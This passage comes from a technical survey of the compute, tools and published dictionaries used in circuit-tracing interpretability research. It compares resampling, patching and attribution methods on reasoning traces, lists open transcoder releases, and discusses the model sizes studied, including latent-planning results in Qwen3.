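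Rosser and colleagues do not claim that the remaining links are causal. Stream leaves out the MLPs and the residual stream, and two matching tokens are a weak test of whether the model still works in the same way. Different heads also focused on key passages as the length of the text changed. Stream could still reduce the number of positions to patch, but a researcher would have to check whether it had discarded any that matter.

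Another option is to train the model to use fewer attention links. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with an 8,192-token window on 5 billion tokens. The fine-tuned model used about 0.4% of its attention links and matched a densely trained version on two retrieval tests, but any circuit found in it describes that model rather than the original. The paper describes contexts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge.

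### Tracing only some of the tokens

Every token in a reasoning trace is a separate prediction, so a 4,000-token trace could have 4,000 attribution graphs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected reasoning tokens and builds compact sentence-level graphs from them. Tracing ten tokens takes ten graphs instead of 4,000, but a graph for a token near the end can still be very large, because about 400,000 active features come before that token. A limit of 7,500 features covers less than 2% of them.

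*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach with exact patching. It patches attention heads at the token just before a particular step, such as the choice of the next premise. The corrupted prompt changes a rule that the model used. This method takes one run per head instead of one for each combination of head and position, but it misses heads that matter only at other positions.

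### Why a sampled trace is harder to study

The methods described so far keep the text fixed. When a model generates a reasoning trace, each token it samples becomes part of the input for the next, so patching an early token can change a later one and all the text after it.

Suppose a trace begins with a plan, carries out a calculation and writes "so the answer is 19". If a researcher patches the plan but leaves the rest of the text in place, the model can copy "19" from the later sentence, and the measured effect is close to zero. But without the plan, the model might never have reached 19. To measure the plan's total effect, the researcher has to have the model rewrite everything after the plan. Sampling is random, so one new trace isn't enough. Even with 100 samples, the standard error is 5 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%.

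### Resampling each sentence

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured these total effects for whole sentences. The study used R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten mathematics problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

For each sentence, they proceeded as follows:

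1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model finish it 100 times, usually with a different sentence in that place.
2. Cut the trace just after the sentence and let the model finish it another 100 times.
3. From the first set, keep only the completions whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets, using the KL divergence.

The completions after one sentence also serve as the completions before the next, so each sentence adds only about 100. If the completions are as long as the text they replace, they average half a trace:

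144 sentences × 100 completions × 2,104 tokens ≈ 30 million tokens

That is for one trace. All 20 would take about 600 million tokens.

Sentences that state a plan or express doubt had more influence on the answer than sentences that do calculations. The same pattern appeared in R1-Distill Llama-8B. An older test, which interrupts the model and forces an answer after each sentence, ranked calculations highest. Bogdan and colleagues argue that this test undervalues early sentences when the model still needs a later step to reach the answer.

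In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first worked toward the wrong answer, 20, and the share of correct completions fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. The share rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal. Forcing the model to answer didn't reveal the importance of that sentence.

When the context almost determines a sentence, few of the 100 resampled replacements differ from it in meaning, and the estimate becomes unreliable if fewer than about ten do.

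### The same trace with cheaper methods

Bogdan and colleagues also tested attention suppression. They stopped all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how the next-token probabilities changed in each later sentence. One forward pass per suppressed sentence gives its direct effect on all later ones. The text stays fixed, so this method doesn't measure how suppressing a sentence would change what the model writes afterward.

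A gradient method instead uses one backward pass to estimate the effect of all earlier sentences on a single target. It could multiply each attention weight by its gradient, as Nanda's variant without a corrupted prompt does. The method takes very little compute when the final answer is the only target, but more compute than suppression when every sentence is a target.

The table gives the compute for one 144-sentence trace, measured in forward passes over the whole trace. Exact patching covers the 1,920 heads of R1-Distill Qwen-14B.

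| Method | Forward-pass equivalents | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, final answer only | 3 | fixed |
| Attention suppression, every sentence | 145 | fixed |
| Gradient, every sentence as a target | 289 | fixed |
| Resampling, 100 completions per sentence | 7,200 | rewritten |
| Exact patching, each head at each position | 8.1 million | fixed |

Suppression takes about a fiftieth of the compute of resampling, and the difference in running time is probably larger because resampling generates text one token at a time. But the two methods' results are only weakly correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.20 over the 20 traces and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is inevitable because suppression measures direct effects and resampling measures total effects. Suppression also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

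Measuring the total effect of internal components would take far more compute than resampling sentences. Patching each of the 1,920 heads at a single sentence and generating 100 completions per patch would take the equivalent of about 96,000 forward passes. Removing heads in large groups is more practical. Bogdan and colleagues did this with "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, and generated 16 new traces for each of 32 problems. Removing 512 receiver heads reduced accuracy from 64% to 28%, while removing other heads from the same layers reduced it to 37%. Removing 128 receiver heads made no significant difference.

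### Reasoning traces in 2026 studies

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) introduces AttriCoT, which removes one unit of a trace at a time and fits linear equations for how each later unit's probability depends on the earlier ones. This removal takes roughly one pass per unit, like attention suppression. In tests on four reasoning models and five datasets, AttriCoT's scores predicted the models' behaviour better than those of alternative methods. The paper suggests future work on methods that use the model's internals to reduce compute.

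In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off reasoning traces after each sentence and made the model answer. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B on mathematics, logic and science questions. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b's traces for one mathematics dataset, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in the Gemma model and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

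They conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no influence on the answer, but their test with altered numbers suggests a weaker claim. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, but in only 72% when they changed half. With the same changes before the boundary, it kept its answer in 61% and 27% of runs. Forced answers also have the weakness that Bogdan and colleagues describe, so the boundary marks where the model can first state its answer, which may be well after the sentence that produced it.

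Scalena and colleagues say this procedure takes too much compute for practical use, because a trace of n sentences needs up to n + 1 forward passes. Storing the trace's keys and values would avoid most of that compute, because the model would then process only the few tokens that ask for and state the answer at each cut. At 15 tokens per cut, a trace of 144 sentences would take about as much compute as one and a half passes over the full trace. Scalena and colleagues instead trained small probes to detect the boundary from the model's activations, which shortened reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

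Scalena and colleagues report that reasoning traces were about 690 tokens long when another answer appeared before the final one, and about 310 when none did. In 2025, Rosser and colleagues analyzed sequences of up to 20,000 tokens, but only their attention patterns. Neither study measures individual components by exact patching. For a model with 1,920 heads, patching each head at each position of a 20,000-token trace would take about 38 million forward passes, even with the text held fixed.

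## Openly released dictionaries, tracing libraries and hosted models

Several groups have published feature dictionaries and tracing software that anyone can download, and some also run models on their own servers for outside researchers. Using a public dictionary avoids training one, which is the largest one-time computation in circuit tracing. Published software removes most of the engineering, and published examples and labels remove some of the work of interpreting features. For every prompt, researchers still have to run the model, compute gradients, verify their explanations with exact interventions and read the graphs.

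### Which models have dictionaries

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders for three small models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and released their code. Public transcoders now cover every layer of models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The open-source library circuit-tracer, from Hanna and colleagues, requires a transcoder for every MLP in the model. Sparse autoencoders only reconstruct activations, so they can't replace the MLPs in the library's attribution graphs. Other methods, such as sparse feature circuits, can use sparse autoencoders.

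Many of the sets are available through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features. Its *Qwen3-4B* page dates that model's transcoders to August 2025, and its *qwen3.5-9b* page dates Alibaba's Qwen-Scope to May 2026. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a set from Fudan University's OpenMOSS team that also covers attention.

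| Set | Models | Type | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | sparse autoencoders; transcoders for 2B | 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | sparse autoencoders | 2024 | Neuronpedia |
| circuit-tracer, cross-layer | Gemma 2 2B (426,000 or 2.5 million features), Llama-3.2-1B (524,000) | cross-layer transcoders | August 2025 | Hanna and colleagues |
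| circuit-tracer, per-layer | Llama-3.2-1B; Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B | per-layer transcoders | 2025 | Hanna and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | sparse autoencoders and per-layer transcoders; cross-layer for 270M and 1B | December 2025 | McDougall and colleagues |
| circuit-tracer, GPT-OSS | GPT-OSS 20B | cross-layer transcoder | listed in 2026 | Hanna and colleagues |
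| OpenMOSS | Qwen3-1.7B | transcoders and attention features | April 2026 | Lin and colleagues |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5-9B | sparse autoencoders on the residual stream | May 2026 | Neuronpedia |
| David Chanin's sets | Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 | sparse autoencoders | by November 2026 | Neuronpedia |

Some smaller releases also work with circuit-tracer. The company BluelightAI has published cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3 and used them to trace how Qwen3-1.7B names the US president of 2010. In April 2026, circuit-tracer added support for TopK transcoders trained at Meta.

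Most of the transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 come in a version with a skip connection, which adds a learned linear map to the usual output:

output = W_dec · f + b_dec + W_skip · x

The extra matrix handles the part of the MLP that behaves linearly, so the features only have to account for the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that this reduced both reconstruction error and the number of nodes a graph needed to reach a given share of the total influence. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends these versions for circuit work. It also suggests using 16,000 features per layer instead of 262,000 on the bigger models, because tracing can otherwise require a very large amount of compute.

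### Software and the hardware it needs

circuit-tracer builds attribution graphs, displays them in a browser and runs interventions on features. When Hanna and colleagues described it in November 2025, the library needed 15 to 40 gigabytes of graphics memory, depending on the model, all on one graphics processor, and didn't support Apple's chips.

The library reads and changes activations through one of two other packages, and the default is TransformerLens. TransformerLens gives the activations of different models standard names and lets a researcher save or overwrite any of them during a run, which is all that activation patching requires. The hardware only has to hold the model and the saved activations. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

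The alternative is NNsight, which works with nearly any language model on Hugging Face, the main public repository of model weights. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) say circuit-tracer can now use any such model once the user writes a simple mapping of its parts. NNsight is slower and uses more memory, but Gemma 3 requires it. The weights of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 alone take up 54 gigabytes.

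According to its PyPI page, version 0.5.0 of circuit-tracer came from a copy of the code under another account, although its citation points to the main repository. Researchers who want to reproduce a result should record which copy they installed.

CircuitKIT covers the methods that work without a dictionary. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, provide one interface for 13 search algorithms, including ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG. They tested six across GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and the other seven only on the indirect-object task in GPT-2. CircuitKIT loads models through TransformerLens, which they say supports more than 200 architectures.

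CircuitKIT can also save compute by rejecting unsuitable data before a search. It checks whether the clean and corrupted prompts have the same number of tokens, whether the model usually answers correctly and whether the logit difference is large enough to measure, then rates the dataset green, yellow or red. If a researcher has no corrupted prompts, CircuitKIT can generate them, for example by swapping one named person for another, or use an algorithm that needs only clean prompts. One such algorithm, IBCircuit, removes the need to write prompt pairs but requires a lot of computation, because it trains a mask for 1,000 epochs by default. The source code is available under a licence with its own terms, which users should read before using it.

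### Models on shared servers

Neuronpedia lets users generate graphs with only a web browser. According to Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, a graph appears a few seconds after the user enters a prompt. The service began with Gemma-2-2B and later added Qwen3-4B, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-1.7B. Graphs for Qwen3-1.7B can include the OpenMOSS attention features and show which pairs of features made one token attend to another, which ordinary graphs leave out.

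The site also labels features automatically, while the local version of circuit-tracer shows example texts and leaves the labels to the user. Lin's labelling method gives a language model the tokens that activate a feature most, the tokens that follow them, and the output tokens that the feature makes more likely. An older method had labelled one feature "citation numbers". Lin's method labelled it "say 8" because the next token was always "8". Lin warns that the short labels may miss patterns that depend on longer passages.

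Anthropic announced the tools on 29 May 2025 in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, and by 13 June users had generated almost 5,000 graphs. Reading them all at two hours each would have taken almost 10,000 hours, so most were probably quick experiments. Neuronpedia's API had also reached 100,000 requests a day. Neuronpedia limits requests per account but raises the limit for researchers for free.

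The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project at Northeastern University, provides free research access to models that few universities could run themselves. Researchers write their interventions with NNsight, and NDIF runs them on its own copy of the model. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B among the models available. The weights of Llama-3.1-405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so holding them in memory would require eleven 80-gigabyte processors.

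The US National Science Foundation pays for much of this. NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern for NDIF, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* says that NDIF uses the DeltaAI computing cluster. NDIF is building a user community through a network of 63 universities and colleges, though that is not a count of how many use it.

Remote access provides processors but doesn't reduce the number of passes. Patching each of Llama-3.1-405B's 16,128 heads still takes 16,130 forward passes per prompt pair. None of the dictionaries in the table covers this model, so NDIF makes it possible to patch the model but not to build attribution graphs for it. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues were planning to connect circuit-tracer to NDIF, which would help with smaller models that have transcoders.

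### One prompt on Gemma-2-2B

A student can use Neuronpedia to trace how Gemma-2-2B completes a 14-token sentence. They need no hardware of their own, and the graph is ready in a few seconds.

The student could also run circuit-tracer on Google Colab, which provides free access to processors with 15 gigabytes of graphics memory. The smallest transcoders for the model have about 16,000 features in each of 26 layers and take up about 4 gigabytes. At a modest 10^13 operations per second, the arithmetic for a graph at the default limits would take nine seconds, plus the time to load files. Testing an explanation with 500 interventions would take about four more seconds.

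Without a released dictionary, the student would first have to train one. Training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features would take 210 to 1,400 H100-hours, depending on the software. At an assumed rental price of $3 per hour, one successful run would cost $630 to $4,200. The free processor would need more than a year for the arithmetic, and it couldn't hold the dictionary in memory.

Storing activations would be another obstacle. Draye and colleagues stored them for Llama-3.2-1B. Scaled up to Gemma-2-2B's layers and width, and to 1 billion tokens, their data would take up about 120 terabytes, or 25 to 35 terabytes after compression. The student could avoid this by computing activations during training, as a training library from EleutherAI does, but would have to recompute them for every new run.

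The new features would have no example texts. Draye and colleagues find examples by running a large sample of text, such as 10 million tokens, through the model. With 2 million features, this takes about 1.4 × 10^17 operations, or four hours on the modest processor.

| | Neuronpedia | Colab with released transcoders | Nothing released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the dictionary | none | none | 210 to 1,400 H100-hours |
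| Storing activations | none | none | 25 to 35 terabytes, or none if recomputed |
| Building the graph | a few seconds | seconds of arithmetic, plus loading | seconds of arithmetic, plus loading |
| Finding example texts | already done | already done | about 4 hours |
| Labelling features | automatic | by hand | by hand |
| Reading the graph | about 2 hours | about 2 hours | about 2 hours |

The two-hour estimate is for experienced circuit tracers, so a student will probably need longer. With released parts, reading takes up nearly all of the time, so faster software would hardly help. The last column leaves out the time needed to write the tracing code, which could easily take longer than everything else.

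A student whose model has no dictionary could use attribution patching on the model's neurons instead. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site published 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November 2026, along with 1.3 million community explanations. For those models, the student may not have to label neurons from scratch.

### Dependence on a few releases

Free dictionaries influence which models researchers choose. Birardi and Paulo ran all their tests on Gemma-2-2B, the only model for which Neuronpedia generated graphs at launch. *NDIF*, a 2026 abstract about the project, says that limited computing power restricts most studies to small models and leaves the most capable systems largely unexplored. Findings from a 2-billion-parameter model may not apply to a much larger one, and more studies of the same small model can't show whether they do.

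Dictionaries also come out well after the models they describe. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, and McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later, on 19 December. Chanin and colleagues were still preparing example pages and labels for some of the models on 28 January. By November 2026 Neuronpedia had sparse autoencoders for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, but its release list showed no transcoders for either. Anyone who wanted attribution graphs for those models would probably have had to train their own transcoders.

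When many groups use one dictionary, they share its mistakes. If it has no feature for some concept, every study that relies on it will find an error node or a misleading substitute in the same place, and agreement between the studies won't reveal the problem. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders introduce errors and miss features that larger ones capture, and that researchers have no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality. Gemma Scope 2 includes a few dictionaries trained from different random starting points, and Gemma-2-2B has both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. Repeating an analysis with a second dictionary is a much better check than repeating it with the first, and takes little more than generating and reading another graph.

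The supply of these resources depends on a few organisations. Google DeepMind says it has given lower priority to basic research on tools such as sparse autoencoders, though it hopes the new release will be useful to others. Neuronpedia relies on support from Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and several smaller funders.

Outside researchers still can't trace circuits in commercial models. Anyone can explore Anthropic's published graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku on Neuronpedia, but generating a new one requires the model's weights and dictionary, which Anthropic hasn't released. Researchers therefore can't choose their own prompts or check whether the published examples are typical.

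## Model sizes studied by academic and industry groups

Published circuit studies cover models from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to Chinchilla (70 billion). Studies of the larger models usually measure much less of the model, so parameter count is a poor guide to how much a group learned.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, picks the letter of the right option in a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and two other standard techniques worked at this size, and identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs that produce the answer. Explaining those heads was harder. Some seemed to track an option's place in the list, but this only partly explained their behavior when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random ones.

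Patching every attention head and MLP, each as a whole, takes only minutes per prompt pair, even in Chinchilla. Other groups could not have done the study with any amount of compute, because DeepMind has not released Chinchilla's weights.

Feature-based studies of open models have stayed at smaller model sizes. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced circuits in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and they call this the largest feature-circuit study of open models so far.

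The table lists representative studies by date. "Component effects" means the researchers measured parts one at a time, without assembling them into a circuit.

| Study | Group | Model and parameters | Components | Method | Result | Reported hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object circuit, 2022 | Redwood Research, UC Berkeley | GPT-2 small, 124 million | attention heads | path patching by hand | circuit | – |
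| Chinchilla study, 2023 | DeepMind | Chinchilla, 70 billion | heads and MLPs | activation patching and related techniques | part of a circuit | – |
| Edge Pruning, 2024 | Princeton | CodeLlama, 13 billion | edges | learned masks | circuit | 32 H100s |
| Haiku graphs, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku, undisclosed | learned features | attribution graphs | one graph per prompt | – |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues, October 2025 | KAUST, Harbin Institute of Technology | GPT-2 small to XL, up to 1.5 billion | edges | ACDC in mixed precision | circuit | 1 H20 |
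| *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, February 2026 | University of Illinois | Gemma 3, 4 billion | learned features | attribution graphs | one graph per prompt | 8 H100s for training, 1 for tracing |
| Hanna and Ameisen, April 2026 | University of Amsterdam, Anthropic | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion | learned features | attribution graphs | one graph per prompt | 1 H200 |
| Zhang and Wang, 2026 | Carnegie Mellon, UC Santa Cruz | GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 9B | heads, neurons, MLP outputs | corrected attribution patching | component effects | – |
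| Zhang and colleagues, October 2026 | Carnegie Mellon, UC Santa Cruz | Qwen3, 32 billion | neurons in three layers | Guided-AP | component effects | 4 L40S |

Measuring effects takes far less compute than finding a circuit. Guided-AP needed about 20 seconds on four GPUs to cover three layers of Qwen3-32B for one indirect-object prompt, so a hundred prompts would take about 2.2 GPU-hours. Edge Pruning took about 1,120 GPU-hours to find one circuit in a model less than half the size of Qwen3-32B.

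### Why small models persist

Wang, Yang and colleagues say they ran their main tests of PAHQ on GPT-2 small because it takes little compute and because most earlier circuit papers used it, which makes comparison fair. They also ran PAHQ on GPT-2 medium, large and XL, but ACDC, the search that PAHQ speeds up, took too much compute on those models even with batching. They therefore compared PAHQ's circuits in the larger models, which had KL divergences of 0.85 to 0.93, with an ACDC circuit from GPT-2 small, which had a KL divergence of 0.79. This comparison does not show how well ACDC would have done on the larger models.

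How much compute limits the choice of model depends on the components being studied. Patching all 1,920 heads in R1-Distill Qwen-14B on a short prompt should take about half a minute, judging by the batched timings for Qwen3-8B, so compute is a weak reason to limit a study of heads to GPT-2 small. Edge-by-edge searches take far longer. Running ACDC on CodeLlama-13B would take nearly eight years on one H100, which is a very good reason to stay with GPT-2 small.

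Researchers also use GPT-2 small because they have already worked out several of its circuits by hand and can score a new search method against them. For another model, someone would first have to do that work again. This reason has weakened now that benchmarks such as MIB measure faithfulness instead of comparing results with known circuits. Tool support is also a weaker reason now that the main libraries cover hundreds of architectures.

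The supply of dictionaries probably limits the size of models in feature-circuit studies more than the compute for tracing does. Hanna and Ameisen tested the behaviour of Qwen3-32B but traced no circuits in it, because the public transcoders they used are only available for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The 32B model's weights take up about 64 gigabytes and would have fit on their H200. They write that circuit work on open models above 8 billion parameters is still rare, and that feature-circuit studies of large models are even rarer because of the lack of open transcoders.

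For *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, researchers at Illinois had to train their own transcoders, on text and images, for a 4-billion-parameter model. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100s, or 480 H100-hours, on Delta, a cluster funded by the National Science Foundation and the state of Illinois. Finding the texts and images that activate the roughly 1,000 features in a single graph took another 20 H100-hours, 60 times as long as computing the graph.

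Researchers surely also use GPT-2 small out of habit, but that is hard to separate from wanting to compare results. Each paper that uses the model adds a result that later papers can compare with their own.

### Latent planning at different sizes

These differences in size matter mainly because small and large models can work differently. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether this is true of planning, in which a model represents a word internally before writing it. They require evidence of two effects. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that fit the planned word.

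Even if a later word can be predicted from a model's activations, the model's representation of that word may not have shaped the words leading up to it. For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next anyway.

The main task uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural ending is "an accountant". Choosing correctly between "a" and "an" depends on a word the model hasn't written yet. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a". The 4B and 8B models got some of the "an" sentences right, and only the 14B model got more than 80% right. Smaller models often found the right answer but didn't make the words before it agree. On a counting task, for example, they worked out that one dog was left but wrote "there are 1 dog".

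In the attribution graph for the accountant sentence, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". The researchers checked this with two interventions:

- Where a model had answered correctly, they set its planning features to zero. Performance fell, but almost only on sentences that needed "an".
- Where a model had failed, they multiplied the planning features by five. This greatly improved the "an" sentences, including in the 4B and 8B models, while boosting random features did not help.

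A simpler explanation would be that the "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" directly. To test this, they repeated the interventions with all other features frozen. The effects were much weaker, so most of the influence passes through other features.

The planning mechanism seems to develop gradually as models get larger. The 4B and 8B models had far fewer planning features active when they failed on "an" sentences than when they succeeded. The two smallest models seldom had any, so a researcher who studied only those two would have found almost no planning features to trace.

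Even the 14B model showed little longer-range planning. The researchers asked the models to complete rhyming couplets, and the 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. They then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those for another. The 14B model switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. To look for backward planning, they removed the last word of the new line and checked whether the remaining words made the new rhyme easier to reach than the original line did. The change in wording made little difference.

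Claude 3.5 Haiku planned better in Anthropic's earlier work. Given a line ending in "grab it", it had a "rabbit" feature active in advance, which controlled both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. This difference is consistent with planning increasing with model size, but Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's size, and the models were also trained differently. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pre-training does little to teach a model to plan, because it always supplies the correct preceding words. Reinforcement learning on a model's own text may do more.

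The 14-billion-parameter figure also comes from one model family and one kind of sentence. The study found no general planning circuit, and a model that planned for "an" often did not plan for a rhyme. A smaller model could show the same kind of mechanism on a more common or easier task.

### Circuits that recur at other sizes

Some mechanisms seem to persist across large differences in model size. Hanna and Ameisen note that the circuit for two-step factual questions in Gemma-2-2B, such as the one about Dallas and Austin, looks similar to the circuit in Claude, a far larger model. They compared two diagrams made by people and did not measure the overlap. Their own results on models from 4B to 14B are better evidence, because the same intervention worked in all three.

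Uddin and colleagues report a measured Jaccard index of 0.82 between the modular addition circuits in 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but this can't be correct as they define the overlap. The circuits have 3,412 and 8,923 edges, so even if the larger contained every edge of the smaller, the index would be only 3,412 / 8,923, or 0.38.

### Whether small open models are enough

Researchers who work on small open models can argue that the methods they develop carry over to larger ones, and there is decent evidence for this. Exact search found circuits with much lower KL divergences than edge attribution patching did in GPT-2 small, and PAHQ did the same in GPT-2 medium, large and XL. Zhang and Wang also measured similar errors for attribution patching on indirect-object sentences in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. Small models also allow exhaustive patching, which is needed to calculate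 these errors.

The argument is limited because accuracy may carry over to larger models while running time does not, as the edge searches show. Zhang and Wang tested no models above 9 billion parameters and leave larger sizes as an open question.

The case for access to larger models is that smaller ones lack some behaviours, so researchers can't trace the mechanisms behind them. Hanna and Ameisen could not study unfaithful chains of thought, in which the written reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, because Qwen3 models up to 14B struggle with such complex tasks. Anthropic had traced examples in Haiku, which outside researchers can't do.

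This problem may shrink as open models become more capable, and Hanna and Ameisen expect circuit tracing to work on more complex planning in those models. Someone would still have to train dictionaries for them, and the leading commercial models will probably have advanced by then too. The planning results are a strong reason to use the largest available model when checking any claim about what language models can't do, but a much weaker reason to stop using GPT-2 small for comparing search algorithms.

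### The distance to frontier models

Companies mostly don't disclose the parameter counts of their leading models, so outsiders can't calculate how much larger those models are than the ones in these studies. Even Haiku, one of the models studied, was the small model of its generation.

Llama-3.1-405B, whose size is public, gives a rough idea of how much larger models can be than those studied. It has 29 times as many parameters as the largest Qwen3 model with a traced circuit, 13 times as many as Qwen3-32B and nearly 6 times as many as Chinchilla. If the compute for training per-layer transcoders grows in proportion to model size, and the amount of training text stays the same, a set for this model would take about 100 times the Illinois group's 480 GPU-hours, or about 49,000 H100-hours. At $3 per hour, that would cost roughly $150,000.

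A large company could easily pay that, but most university groups would need a grant or time on a shared cluster. They would also need software that can split the model across several processors, which circuit-tracer couldn't do in 2025.
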